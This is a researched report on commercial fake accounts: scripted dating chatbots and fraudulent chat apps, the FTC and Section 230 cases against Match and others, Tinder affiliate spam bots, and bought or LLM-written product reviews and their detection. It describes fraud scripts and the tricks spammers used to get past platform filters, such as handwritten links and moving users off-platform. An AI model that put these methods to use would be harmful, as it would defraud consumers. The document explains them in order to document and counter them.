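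The lowest count of victims is hard to believe. If fewer than 100,000 people had lost 1 billion yuan, their average loss would have been over 10,000 yuan, the price of 50 memberships. Moucheng's users lost less than 340 yuan each, which fits a man paying once or twice and then giving up.

To study apps of this type, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dating with Scambots*, collected more than 2.5 million Android apps between April and August 2017, nearly all from Chinese app stores. They searched the names and descriptions for phrases such as "secret dating", kept the apps that could take payments, and grouped those that shared most of their code and images. They then tested up to three apps from each group by hand. This left 967 fraudulent apps in 22 families.

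To see how the fake members behaved, the researchers registered a man and a woman on one app from each family. Within a short time, 2 to 14 accounts contacted each man, but on almost every app the woman received no messages. On 16 of the 22 apps the man had to pay to reply, and the others allowed him at most three free messages. The few replies he got had nothing to do with what he had written. On one app, two different women asked him "Where are you from?" in the same minute. After the researchers bought premium memberships on all 22 apps, for about $176 in total, the messages stopped on every app.

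Hu and colleagues concluded that most of the accounts were chatbots. They had less direct evidence for this than for the fraud itself, because they found scripted conversations in the files of only three apps. The accounts' silence after payment would look the same if underpaid workers had sent the first messages. In the largest family, about 95% of the profiles they collected from three apps shared their pictures, but all three apps used the same server, and a company selling one membership list under several names would produce the same overlap even if the members were real. The test with male and female accounts is more convincing, since real strangers would be unlikely to approach every new man, ignore nearly every new woman and lose interest as soon as the man had paid.

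The study also suggests why raids on individual companies may achieve little. Developers appear to have sold the same app to many publishers. One app's code contained a list matching each version to its publisher's payment account. One person could be the legal representative of several publishing companies, so if a store removed one company's apps, the other companies' apps stayed on sale. Antivirus programs were little help. Only 5% of the apps set off more than ten of the scanning engines the researchers tried, perhaps because an app that charges for a conversation does nothing technically unusual.

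Hu and colleagues estimated that the 967 apps had earned between $200 million and $2 billion. They assumed that 1% to 10% of 2.4 billion downloads led to a payment, a range they took from press reports of individual cases. The download counts may be inflated, because the publishers were also manipulating their rankings with fake reviews on a large scale. The business could have been much larger than the 1 billion yuan in the police case, but the estimate is too rough to support a stronger claim.

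The reports from January 2018 end with the arrests and record no convictions. A later case, which involved people instead of programs, did lead to convictions. Caixin Global's *Dating Apps Build a Business Around Catfishing Older Men* (2026) describes Zhilian, an app launched in late 2023 that recruited women and trained them to use fake profiles and life stories. The women built emotional ties with male users, who then bought them virtual gifts. In April 2026 Chinese courts ruled that this was fraud and sentenced more than 100 defendants. The scheme had taken more than 34 million yuan from over 7,000 victims.

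That is nearly 5,000 yuan a victim, roughly fourteen times what Moucheng took from each user. The two apps may have counted victims differently, but one would expect such a gap if a scripted bot can sell little more than a membership, while a worker who keeps up a relationship can go on asking for money.

### Match Group and messages from flagged accounts

Match Group, the largest American dating company, was taken to court over fake members it had not created. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) concerned Match.com, where anyone could create a profile for free but only subscribers could read and answer messages. When someone wrote to a non-subscriber, Match sent the non-subscriber an email advertising the contact, with lines such as "You caught his eye" and an invitation to subscribe.

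According to the FTC, Match knew that many of these admirers were probably fraudulent because its own systems had flagged their accounts. It withheld flagged accounts' messages from paying subscribers until it had finished a fraud review, but it emailed non-subscribers about such contacts immediately. Somebody who subscribed to read the message then found either a scammer or, if Match had since finished its review and deleted the account, a notice that the profile was unavailable. According to Match's own analysis, which the FTC cited, people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of an email about a fraudulent contact.

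That number is evidence of how often people subscribed on the day they received the emails, and that the company could measure this. It is weaker evidence of how many people the emails persuaded, since some would have subscribed that day anyway. Match rejected the charges and accused the FTC of relying on selected data. The flagged accounts were not necessarily bots.

Match's main defence was Section 230, a provision that Congress passed in 1996. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter that it chooses to print, but a forum is generally not liable for a defamatory post. The defence has three parts:

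1. The defendant runs an online service.
2. The claim would hold it responsible as the publisher or speaker of some content.
3. Another person provided that content.

Under the law, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing content is its provider, so a company loses the protection for material that it helped to make. American courts have mostly applied the protection even where a service knew that a post was unlawful. The law has an exception for federal criminal prosecutions, but not for civil suits by agencies such as the FTC.

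In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade of the federal court in northern Texas dismissed the two counts against Match about fraudulent messages, one for deceiving non-subscribers and one for exposing them to scams. He held that both depended on content the scammers had provided. Three other counts, about Match's treatment of its own customers, went ahead.

Both sides have good arguments. Congress wrote Section 230 partly because a New York court had held in 1995 that a service that removed some offensive posts could be liable for those it missed. If Match's fraud flags had counted against it, a company that never looked for scammers would have faced less legal risk than one that did. Almost every platform also sends automatic notices of new messages, and few could check each sender first. But the FTC objected to Match's own conduct, not to what the scammers had written. It objected that Match's emails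 presented a suspect account as a romantic prospect, and that Match protected subscribers from contacts it was using to recruit nonsubscribers.

In an earlier case, *Anthony v. Yahoo* (2006), a customer of Yahoo's dating service alleged that the company had invented profiles and sent them to people whose subscriptions were about to run out, to get them to renew. Yahoo also invoked Section 230. The federal court in northern California refused to dismiss the fraud claims, because a company accused of creating the profiles could not say that someone else had provided them. For the same reason, Section 230 would have been of little use to JDI or Ashley Madison's owner.

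The customer in *Anthony* made a second claim, much closer to the one against Match. He alleged that Yahoo sent out profiles written by real people who had since left the service, as though they were still looking for a partner. The court let this claim proceed as well, because the alleged deception lay in how Yahoo presented the profiles, not in what they contained. The same reasoning could have saved the FTC's claim, because scammers' messages were also content written by others that the company allegedly misrepresented. But one federal trial court's decision does not bind another, and the parties in *Anthony* settled before a verdict.

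Match settled the rest of the FTC's case in August 2025 for $14 million. Dating Pro's *Dating industry digest* calls the payment a fine, but Match agreed to it. The FTC had accused the company of advertising a six-month guarantee without properly disclosing the conditions, locking customers out of their accounts after they disputed a charge, and making it hard to cancel. Match had to change all three practices. The settlement did not cover the allegations about fraudulent messages, which the court had thrown out three years earlier.

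### Who made the fakes, and who answered for them

| | JDI Dating | Lovoo | Chinese chat apps | Match.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the fakes | The company, with software | The company, according to prosecutors | App companies, with software | Outside scammers |
| Legal route | FTC lawsuit and settlement | Criminal inquiry, ended by a payment | Police raids and arrests | FTC lawsuit, partly dismissed, then a settlement |
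| Money | $616,165 paid | €1.2 million paid | About 1 billion yuan taken from users | $14 million paid, for other practices |
| What changed | Bots allowed only with a clear disclosure | New checks and reports on fakes | Apps closed | New rules on guarantees, disputes and cancellation |

The criminal cases moved faster and frightened people more. Lovoo's directors were in custody on the day of the raid, whereas Thomas, whom the FTC named personally, faced only a payment and years of reporting duties. But the criminal cases did little for customers. Lovoo's payment went largely to charities, and the reports of the Chinese raids mention no refunds. In the American cases, the money at least went to an agency that could refund customers.

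The payments are a poor guide to which company did the most harm. Match paid more than twenty times as much as JDI, but to resolve claims about a guarantee and a cancellation process. Nobody has published JDI's revenue from the Virtual Cupids, so it is unclear whether the $616,165 it paid was most of that revenue or a small part. A comparable revenue estimate exists only for Lovoo, and it comes from leaked files that the company disputed.

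American law now treats a dating company much more harshly for writing its own bots than for profiting from other people's. JDI had to disclose its fakes before a customer enrolled, but Match had no such duty to the people it emailed about accounts it had flagged. A company can therefore stop using its own bots and still gain subscriptions from fakes that outsiders bring to its site, as long as it doesn't help create them. Match Group says it removes such accounts, and it has reason to, since members who meet scammers may leave. The congressional inquiry into scammers on Tinder and Hinge suggests that this incentive has not been enough to solve the problem.

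## Advertising bots on Tinder and other dating apps

Many of the fake accounts that outsiders create on dating apps are advertisements. The account matches with a user, exchanges a few scripted lines and sends a link to a webcam, "verification" or game site. If the user signs up or downloads something, the affiliate who runs the account earns a commission. The dating app earns nothing from this, so it has a reason to remove these accounts.

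### CyberLover

In December 2007 a Russian website advertised CyberLover, a program that it said could flirt with ten women at once in chat rooms and persuade them to give their phone numbers. According to Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), buyers could also set it to attract men, or to persuade people to visit a website or top up mobile phone credit. The program stored the information it collected.

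PC Tools, an Australian antivirus company, warned that identity thieves could use the software. InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* (2007) reported the company's claims, and the Washington State Office of the Attorney General repeated the press reports on its blog. Naughton (2007), in *Russian virus could infect the world*, described a bot that patiently seduced its victims, but added that its makers marketed it as a way for men and women to meet. A site employee told Reuters that the software gathered only what people volunteered.

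CyberLover is poorly documented. The claims about it come from a seller who boasted that no woman had yet noticed she was talking to a program, and from a company that sold protection against such programs. It was not due to go on sale until February 2008. Reuters named no victim and quoted nobody who had chatted with it. iTnews' *Online love seekers warned of flirt-bots* mentioned sceptics who thought the program would give itself away as soon as the conversation moved on from romance. The reports show that somebody in 2007 expected flirting software to sell, but they are weak evidence that anyone used it to steal.

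The psychologist Robert Epstein published a first-hand account of a similar deception the same year. *From Russia, with Love*, in Scientific American, describes nearly four months of letters from "Ivana", whom he had met through a dating service. The letters ignored his specific questions. He finally sent a line of random characters and got back a long letter about Ivana's mother. Epstein, who had once directed a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people, concluded that Ivana was a chatbot. He never found the operator, though, and a person pasting prepared letters to dozens of men could have sent the same reply.

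### Two Tinder scripts

Tinder shows users people nearby and lets two users exchange messages once each has liked the other, a condition bots could easily meet. In 2013 the security company Symantec found spam accounts that matched with a user as soon as he liked them, presumably because they had already liked him, and then waited for him to write first.

The script was crude. One bot asked a man whether they had spoken before and said it was 22, then asked again and said it was 24, while its profile said 26. It soon offered a webcam session and sent a link to a site that wanted his credit card, supposedly to check his age. It had scripted reassurances for anyone who worried about the card. A pre-ticked box upgraded him to a "platinum" membership, which included trials of two more sites. These charged him up to $80 a month unless he cancelled within 7 and 10 days.

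By 2016 the bots were luring users with promises of safety. Symantec recorded one that opened with "Wanna eat cookie dough together some time?" and, after a few messages, asked whether Tinder had verified the user. It told him that verification was a free service to make sure a date wasn't a serial killer. Tinder had no such service, but the year before it had begun putting blue ticks on celebrities' profiles, which may have made the story easier to believe.

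The link led to one of 13 websites, most with "tinder" in the address, that copied the app's logo and promised free verification. The user chose a password, gave an email address and entered his card details for a "secure age verification". In return he was supposed to get the woman's phone number. He was also enrolled in trials of erotic video and webcam sites, under terms in fine print that the page could hide by shrinking the frame around it. If he did not cancel, three sites billed him a total of $118.76 a month.

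Those sites kept the subscriptions and paid the operator for the referral, though Symantec could not find out how much. *Deceptive affiliate marketing offers* (2025), a set of conference slides, describes how such payments usually work. A merchant gives its offer to an affiliate network, which publishes it to affiliates and tracks the customers they bring in. The merchant pays the commission to the network, which passes it on to the affiliate. A dating bot reaches its audience for little more than the cost of a fake account, whereas affiliates normally pay for advertising space. The slides quote an estimate that the users of a single tracking program bought $400 million of Facebook ads a year.

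### What a sign-up was worth

In 2014 Symantec estimated that operators earned up to £4 for each person who joined an explicit dating site and up to £40 if the person became a premium member, according to Built In's *TeleSign and Tinder partner to reduce spam traffic*. Tech Monitor reported that one webcam campaign drew 500,000 clicks between late January and mid-April that year. Symantec did not know how many of the visitors joined, but if, for illustration, one click in a hundred had led to a sign-up at £4, the operator would have made £20,000.

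Kaspersky's *Booby trapped app* reports that 70% of men clicked on links that attractive matches sent them. The figure comes from Inbar Raz of PerimeterX, a company that sold protection against bots. Kaspersky, which also sells security software, does not explain how he measured it. Security vendors gain customers when a threat looks large, so their estimates of scale deserve more doubt than the scripts and web pages they copied.

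Running such a bot took little skill. Kushner, whose Rolling Stone investigation was mainly about sites that ran their own bots, pointed out that free chatbot software had been around for decades and that anyone could adapt it. The chatbot developer Bruce Wilcox told him that people who want to talk about sex online don't need much convincing.

*Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) gives better evidence of how people divided the work. It analysed 6,519 posts from tutorials on Hackforums, a criminal forum where members taught one another to impersonate women and sell sexual pictures. Some members traded sets of photographs, usually stolen, for about $20. Others wrote the guides, and others chatted with customers, sometimes using keyboard shortcuts for stock phrases. The guides listed 21 dating services as places to find customers.

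Most of these people typed their own messages, but some also earned commissions from men who would not buy pictures. One member reported earning around 40 cents for each phone app that a man installed, and another reported $15 for each "age verification" with a credit card. If those rates were typical, one card verification paid more than 35 app installs did, which would explain why so many Tinder scripts ended with a demand for a card number.

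Some of the sites buying this traffic had fake members too. Krebs on Security's *Porn Spam Botnet Has Evil Twitter Twin* (2017) describes fake female Twitter accounts that earned commissions in the same way. The security firm ZeroFOX found that many of the dating sites these accounts advertised admitted in their policies that the sites' owners ran most of the profiles.

Raz tried to find the people behind the Tinder bots while travelling to conferences. In Copenhagen, his 57 matches listed only 11 professions, and most claimed to be models. Their messages were identical except for the last four characters of the link, perhaps a code for tracking clicks. He found 61 web domains tied to one internet address and linked campaigns on different continents to a single email account, whose owner used false names and addresses in Marseille. He never identified that person. On OkCupid, where the bots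 were clumsier, he traced an operator to a real Facebook account with photographs of him holding stacks of cash.

### Filters and ways around them

In 2013 Tinder users could block a spam account but could not report it inside the app. HuffPost's *How To Avoid Fake Tinder Profiles* quotes an assurance from that time that spam would "no longer be an issue". The next year bots returned to advertise a phone game called Castle Clash. They told men they were relaxing with the game and sent a link, which took Americans to the game but British users to surveys and dubious competitions for supermarket vouchers, according to Bitdefender's *Tinder Invaded by Bots Spreading 'Castle Clash' Downloads*. The game's developer said it was already investigating. Global Dating Insights (2014) reported that a later bot used the same script and username to advertise a webcam site.

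Spammers also began to print prices and web addresses for supposed prostitutes on profile photographs, which got them past filters that checked only profile text. Tinder announced a "major technical solution" in July 2014 and said it had already seen a significant decrease in spam.

In August, complaints about spam texts and calls that mentioned Tinder first appeared in the records of Pindrop, a phone-security company. By September they made up 0.31% of the phone scams it tracked. Bandyopadhyay and Bradford, writing for Pindrop, concluded that the bots had survived and were now asking for phone numbers to send the links by text. The timing supports their conclusion, and Built In describes the same shift, but Pindrop's data are not enough to tell whether there were as many bots as before.

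Tinder next made it harder to open an account. In 2015 it hired TeleSign, a company that scores phone numbers for risk. Total Telecom's *Tinder spam traffic cut 90% by TeleSign* explains that when a new account's number looked suspicious, Tinder could require the user to enter a code sent to that phone. Anyone registering fake accounts in bulk then needed a supply of working numbers, which made each account more expensive. Tinder's technology chief called the system "100 percent accurate" and credited it with cutting spam traffic by about 90%. Neither company published the data behind those figures. In early 2016 Kushner quoted Satnam Narang of Symantec as saying that "the majority of the matches are often bots", and Narang gave no data either. Both claims can be true only if some users saw far more spam than others.

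Later measures had similar results:

- In January 2020 Tinder began to roll out photo verification with a blue tick, as Morris (2020), in *Tinder rolls out verification service to curb catfishing*, reported. A real service now existed that a bot could pretend to be sending users to.
- By June 2021 spammers were uploading profile pictures with web addresses written out by hand, according to Vumetric's *Tinder spam campaign hides "handwritten" links in profile images* (2021). Software probably finds handwriting harder to read than printed text.
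- Other spammers put the name of a social media account in their profile and sent the link from there. Tenable's *Instagram Porn Bots Evolve Methods for Peddling Adult Dating Spam* describes similar chains on Instagram, where bots steered people to a second fake account. Tinder decided in 2023 to remove social media names that people used for promotion.

Match Group (2023), Tinder's owner, stopped nearly 5 million bots and spam accounts at sign-up or shortly afterwards across its apps in the first three months of 2023. Courthouse News Service reports that when the FTC sued Match in 2019, the company had claimed to block 96% of bots and fake accounts within a day. Like Meta's percentage, this figure leaves out the fakes that nobody noticed.

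An email filter can treat an unsolicited message as a warning sign, but on a dating site every first message comes from a stranger, so the site has to look for other signs. *Quit Playing Games With My Heart* (Huang, Stringhini and Yong, 2015) describes a Chinese dating site with more than 10 million users that had separate systems to detect suspicious behaviour, shared internet addresses, duplicate photographs and telltale words. The site set these systems to catch as many fakes as possible, even though that meant flagging more real members, and had staff review the flagged accounts.

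Over 11 months in 2012 and 2013, the staff confirmed 510,503 scam accounts, of which 374,051 (73%) advertised escort services. The site's experts and police reported that bots usually ran these accounts, alone or in small numbers. Most scam accounts wrote to at least 100 members, while half of the real members wrote to four or fewer. Two of the researchers helped build the detection systems, but people checked every account, so the study is stronger evidence than a vendor's blog. The 73% probably overstates the advertisers' share of all scammers on the site, because accounts that send contact details in their first message are the easiest to catch.

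### The same lure in recent years

The FBI's *New Verification Schemes Target Users of Online Dating Platforms* (April 2024) warned of a scheme almost identical to the one from 2016, including the mention of serial killers. The fraudster now moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging service before sending the link, so the dating app could not filter it. The linked site carried fake news articles that made the verification process look legitimate. After entering a card number, the victim landed on a low-quality dating site that charged a monthly fee. The FBI did not say whether people or software wrote the messages.

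The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. ExpressVPN, a seller of privacy software, describes automation tools that their makers openly market to affiliates and agencies for adult content. The marketing site Born2Invest listed an affiliate programme that paid $2.50 to $8 for each lead in 2025, so the commissions that had supported the earlier bots were still available. Greig reports that the congressional inquiry found that profile views of the median scammer on Tinder rose by more than 700% between May 2024 and December 2025. According to the inquiry, Match Group knew that Tinder was more likely to show a scammer's profile than a regular user's. An advertising bot would benefit from this as much as a romance scammer, but the inquiry did not count the two separately.

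### Why affiliates rarely face charges

There seems to be no publicly known prosecution of an affiliate for running bots on Tinder, although American law does reach affiliates. A group of them settled charges over more than 30 million deceptive text messages, according to the FTC's *Marketers Who Sent 'Gift Card' and 'Free iPhone' Text Spam*. The FTC also acted against Copeac, an affiliate network it accused of recruiting marketers who sold diet products through fake news sites.

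Dating bots are a harder target. A victim charged $118.76 a month loses far less than a victim of romance-baiting, and may not connect the charge on his card with the Tinder profile he talked to. The affiliate never takes the payment, and the merchant can say it did not know how the affiliate found customers. Identifying a single operator can also take a lot of work, and Raz failed to name the one behind the Marseille addresses.

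Hutchings and Pastrana also found no prosecutions of the picture sellers. They thought many victims did not realise they had been cheated or were too embarrassed to go to the police, who give small frauds low priority. They proposed that dating and payment services accept anonymous reports, so that a man could have a fake account closed without telling anyone what he had tried to buy.

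## Fake product and business reviews

A fake review on a product page or map listing can mislead every shopper who reads it, without the back-and-forth a dating bot needs to keep someone interested until they pay. In the best-documented schemes, people wrote most of the reviews, so the accounts behind them are closer to sockpuppets than to social bots, although sellers have used software for some of the work.

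### How sellers buy reviews

Until October 2016, Amazon let reviewers accept free products from sellers if they disclosed the gift. After Amazon banned the practice, sellers continued it in private Facebook groups. The Hustle's *5-star phonies* reports finding more than 150 such groups in two weeks, where sellers offered free products, and often a commission, for five-star reviews.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked these groups from October 2019 to June 2020. On an average day it found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and some 568 requests for reviews. That makes roughly 13,000 requests a day, though many must have been repeat requests for the same products.

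A purchase usually went like this:

1. A seller, or a broker working for several sellers, posted a picture of the product in a group.
2. A member who wanted it sent the broker a link to their Amazon profile, so that the broker could check that the account looked like an ordinary shopper's.
3. The member bought the product on Amazon with their own money.
4. Some days later the member posted a five-star review and sent the broker proof.
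5. The broker refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a few dollars.

Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase" because the member had bought the product. A bot would have needed a payment card, a delivery address and a believable shopping history to earn the same label, so paying a person was often cheaper. The review also costs the seller less than the product's price. For example, if a $20 product costs $6 to make and ship and Amazon keeps $3 in commission, the seller loses $9 after refunding the buyer, and the purchase still counts as a sale in Amazon's rankings.

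Other sellers rely on people they already control, such as employees and relatives, or hire strangers. Smalley (2026) reported in *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* that an October 2026 FTC complaint accused Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company that offered help to sextortion victims, of paying Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs. Specialised websites sell reviews in bulk. Osborne (2026) found in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that these sites coordinate either individuals or bots.

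LLMs have made fake reviews almost free to write, but somebody still has to post them from an account that looks real. In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleged that one provider had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), he generated reviews with AI, recruited paid reviewers through the messaging app Telegram, and gave his clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

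### What bought reviews do to ratings and sales

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews in the Facebook groups, then tracked each product's ratings, sales rank, prices and advertising on Amazon. They could see sellers trying to buy reviews, while most earlier researchers had to guess which reviews were fake. Some of the products already had many reviews and high ratings, so the trade was not limited to unknown newcomers.

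Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly after a seller started buying reviews, but only briefly. Sales rose too, though that alone does not prove that the reviews were the cause, because a seller might also buy advertisements in the same week. The effect of the reviews could be measured separately because Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual for a few weeks in the spring of 2020. Sellers who bought reviews in that period were just as willing to cheat as other buyers, but they lost many of the reviews they had paid for. Comparing them with sellers who bought at other times showed that the reviews greatly increased sales.

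He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that products' average ratings fell after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, and that the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for young products. They concluded that mostly low-quality products used fake reviews and that the trade harmed consumers. Some economists have suggested that fake reviews might work like advertising, by helping shoppers discover good new products that have no reviews and therefore no buyers. If that were usually the case, ratings should hold up after the buying ends, since real customers would be satisfied.

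Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already made the extra sales. For a seller deciding whether to use fake reviews, this delay matters more than how many reviews Amazon eventually removes.

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, uses software to hide reviews that it flags as suspicious. Anyone can still view the hidden reviews, so researchers can study them. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, collected 316,415 reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area and found that Yelp had filtered about 16% of the reviews. The filtered reviews were more extreme than the rest, both positive and negative.

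Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains had fewer of them, probably because diners already know what to expect from a chain and rely less on Yelp. Suspicious negative reviews were more common for restaurants that faced more competition, which suggests that rivals wrote some of them. Luca told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that the pattern depended on competition and incentives and was not a matter of "a few rotten apples".

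The 16% is only an indirect measure of fraud, because Yelp's filter probably hides some honest reviews and misses some false ones. Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews. They found the same kinds of business there, which is good evidence for their findings about motive but does little to establish whether the true share of fake reviews is 10% or 25%.

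### Detecting fakes from their wording

The best-known attempt to detect fake reviews from their text is a 2011 paper by Ott, Choi, Cardie and Hancock, *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They treated 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels as honest. They also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar per review to write 400 flattering reviews of the same hotels without having stayed there.

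Three undergraduates tried to pick out the false reviews in a set of 160 of these. The best was right 62% of the time and the worst 53%, and two of the three did not do statistically better than guessing. They also tended to believe the reviews were genuine. A classifier that counted words, pairs of words and psychological categories of vocabulary was right nearly 90% of the time. Honest reviewers wrote about concrete and spatial details, such as the bathroom or the location. The paid writers more often mentioned the hotel's name, the city and their own companions, perhaps because they had not stayed in a room they could describe.

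This success did not carry over well to a real website. In 2013 Mukherjee, Venkataraman, Liu and Glance trained a similar word-based classifier on reviews that Yelp had filtered out and reviews it had published, and its accuracy fell to about 68%. Accuracy rose to about 86% when they instead used reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews an account posted in a day, how far its ratings differed from other people's and how often it repeated itself. The study used Yelp's filter to label reviews as fake, so these figures measure agreement with Yelp, whose filter may itself rely on reviewers' behaviour.

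Because most reviews are genuine, the difference between 90% and 68% accuracy greatly changes the share of flagged reviews that are fake. Suppose that 160 of every 1,000 reviews are fake, an estimate based on Yelp's filter, and that the classifier is equally accurate on fake and genuine reviews. At 90% accuracy it flags 144 fake reviews and 84 genuine ones, so 63% of the flagged reviews are fake. At 68% it flags about 109 fake reviews and 269 genuine ones, so only 29% are fake. If a site deleted every review the less accurate classifier flagged, most of the deleted reviews would be genuine.

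### Detecting fakes from their accounts

Shared reviewers have proved harder to disguise. Brokers draw on a limited pool of people, so products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. Two unrelated products, such as a phone case and a garlic press, rarely have a dozen reviewers in common by chance.

He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two other researchers tested this idea in a second study from 2022, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, using the products they had seen in the Facebook groups. They linked products that shared reviewers and found that products whose sellers had bought fake reviews clustered tightly together. A model could accurately identify these products from the network. Another method could find the clusters even without data on which sellers had bought reviews.

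The researchers argued that a seller can easily change the wording of a review, but that avoiding detection through the network costs money because the seller would have to find reviewers who had not worked for anyone else. Timing is also hard to disguise, because a seller who wants a quick lift in sales needs the reviews to arrive close together. A network can show that a seller has probably bought reviews for a product, but it cannot prove which ones. It also cannot detect a shop owner who asks five relatives for one review each.

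### What language models changed

LLMs further weakened detection methods based on a review's text. The vocabulary of the workers in the 2011 study helped identify their fake reviews, but an LLM can add plausible details, such as a description of a hotel bathroom, when asked. In a 2025 study from the University of Nottingham, *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to distinguish real product reviews from ones an LLM had written. They were right 50.8% of the time, almost exactly chance. The LLMs tested on the same task did no better.

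Companies that sell detection software have tried to estimate how many published reviews are AI-written. In late 2024, The Transparency Company analyzed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged about 14% likely to be fake and identified 2.3 million, about 3% of the total, as partly or wholly AI-written. In 2025, Pangram checked nearly 30,000 prominent reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products and classed 909, about 3%, as AI-written. Both firms profit from concern about such reviews, and neither can know who wrote a given review.

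An AI-written review is also not necessarily fake. About 93% of the reviews that Pangram identified as AI-written carried Amazon's verified-purchase label. Some reviewers may have been honest customers who used a chatbot to edit their opinions, while others may have been members of refund groups who used one to write their praise. Platforms cannot tell which from the text alone, so they have to rely more heavily on accounts, purchases and timing.

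Platforms' own removal counts are large:

| Company | Reviews blocked or removed in 2024 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 275 million | Suspected fakes that it blocked |
| Google | More than 240 million | All reviews that broke its rules |
| Trustpilot | 4.5 million | Fakes, about 7% of the 61 million reviews submitted |

Google's figure was 170 million the year before. As with Meta's fake accounts, a rise in removals does not show that fakes became more common. Only Trustpilot's figure comes with an overall total, so readers can judge the proportion.

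Shoppers have also begun to use AI models to read reviews for them. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports Trustpilot's argument that reviews now matter commercially beyond the review sites, because people use AI to research purchases. Trustpilot has an interest in saying this because it earns its money from businesses that collect reviews. But if AI assistants do repeat what reviewers wrote, a seller's fake reviews could influence customers who never see them.

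### The first cases

In September 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, announced the results of Operation Clean Turf. His investigators had posed as the owners of a Brooklyn yogurt shop and called firms that promise to improve a business's position in search results. Several offered to write fake reviews as part of the service. The firms paid freelancers in countries such as the Philippines and Bangladesh $1 to $10 a review and disguised the IP addresses the reviews were posted from.

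Nineteen companies agreed to stop and paid a total of about $350,000, a sum that MetroMBA's *BU, Harvard Professors Publish Research on Fraudulent Yelp Reviews* also gives. The average payment, a little over $18,000, was much more than a freelancer's fee, but a busy company might regard it as a tolerable advertising cost.

In June 2018 the criminal court in Lecce, Italy, sentenced the owner of PromoSalento, a business that sold TripAdvisor reviews to hotels and restaurants, to nine months in prison and ordered him to pay about €8,000 in costs and damages. The court treated writing reviews under a false identity as a crime, and TripAdvisor had supplied evidence to the prosecution. The other cases in this section led to payments or bans on certain conduct, or are unfinished.

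In February 2019, the FTC brought its first case over paid reviews on an independent shopping site. Cure Encapsulations sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon, and its owner, Naftula Jacobowitz, had paid the website amazonverifiedreviews.com to post reviews of it. According to the FTC, he told the website's operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. The settlement set a judgment of $12.8 million, but the FTC suspended nearly all of it once the company had paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes.

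### How the Supreme Court cut the FTC's power to recover money

The FTC obtained the Cure Encapsulations judgment under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, a shortcut to money judgments that the Supreme Court closed two years later in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Scott Tucker, who controlled AMG, ran payday lending companies that misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. In April 2021 all nine justices agreed that Section 13(b) gave courts no power to order such payments.

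Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion rested on the wording and structure of the Act. Section 13(b) provides for injunctions when someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It therefore concerns conduct that a court can still prevent, whereas repayment concerns harm already done. Congress dealt with repayment in Section 19, under which the FTC must either show that the company broke a specific trade rule or first win an administrative case, and generally has three years to claim. Those conditions would have had little purpose if the agency could skip them by suing under Section 13(b).

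The FTC's best argument was that lower courts had accepted the shortcut for about four decades, that Congress had amended the Act in that time without ending it, and that the agency had returned billions of dollars to consumers. Breyer replied that Congress's silence did not show approval and that the FTC could ask Congress for the power, which Congress has not granted.

Roomster, a site for finding rooms and flatmates, charged people for access to listings that it described as verified. In August 2022 the FTC and six states alleged that many of the listings were fake and that Roomster had promoted its app with tens of thousands of bought reviews. One man had sold it more than 20,000 of them. He settled at once, agreeing to pay the states $100,000 and to cooperate in the case against Roomster.

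The states' own consumer laws still allowed courts to award money, and without the states the FTC would have had a much weaker claim to any payment. The 2023 settlement set a judgment of $36.2 million and civil penalties of $10.9 million, but Roomster and its owners had to pay only $1.6 million because they could not afford more. All of that money went to the states.

Companies could still agree to pay. In 2023 the vitamin maker Bountiful settled a case about "review hijacking", in which a seller merges a new product's Amazon page with that of an older one so that the new product inherits its stars. Bountiful paid $600,000, which the law firm Revision Legal describes as civil fines, but the FTC used the money to compensate customers, sending them more than $527,000. The shoe seller Hey Dude paid $1.95 million for suppressing bad reviews and breaking an older rule on internet orders, according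 to the FTC. In that case the agency could seek money under the older rule but not under its claim about the reviews.

### The American rule of 2024

A trade rule on reviews would let the FTC use Section 19 without winning an administrative case first, and would add civil penalties. The commissioners unanimously approved such a rule, as Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced* (2024) reported that August. It took effect on 21 October 2024. The lawyer Dudukovich (2026), in *Seeing Stars*, lists six banned practices:

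- writing, buying, selling or publishing reviews by people who don't exist, who never used the product or who misdescribe their experience
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- reviews by managers, staff or their close relatives that fail to disclose the connection
- review websites that look independent but belong to a company whose products they cover
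- suppressing bad reviews by intimidation, or by hiding them and implying that the rest are complete
- buying or selling fake signs of influence, such as followers and likes

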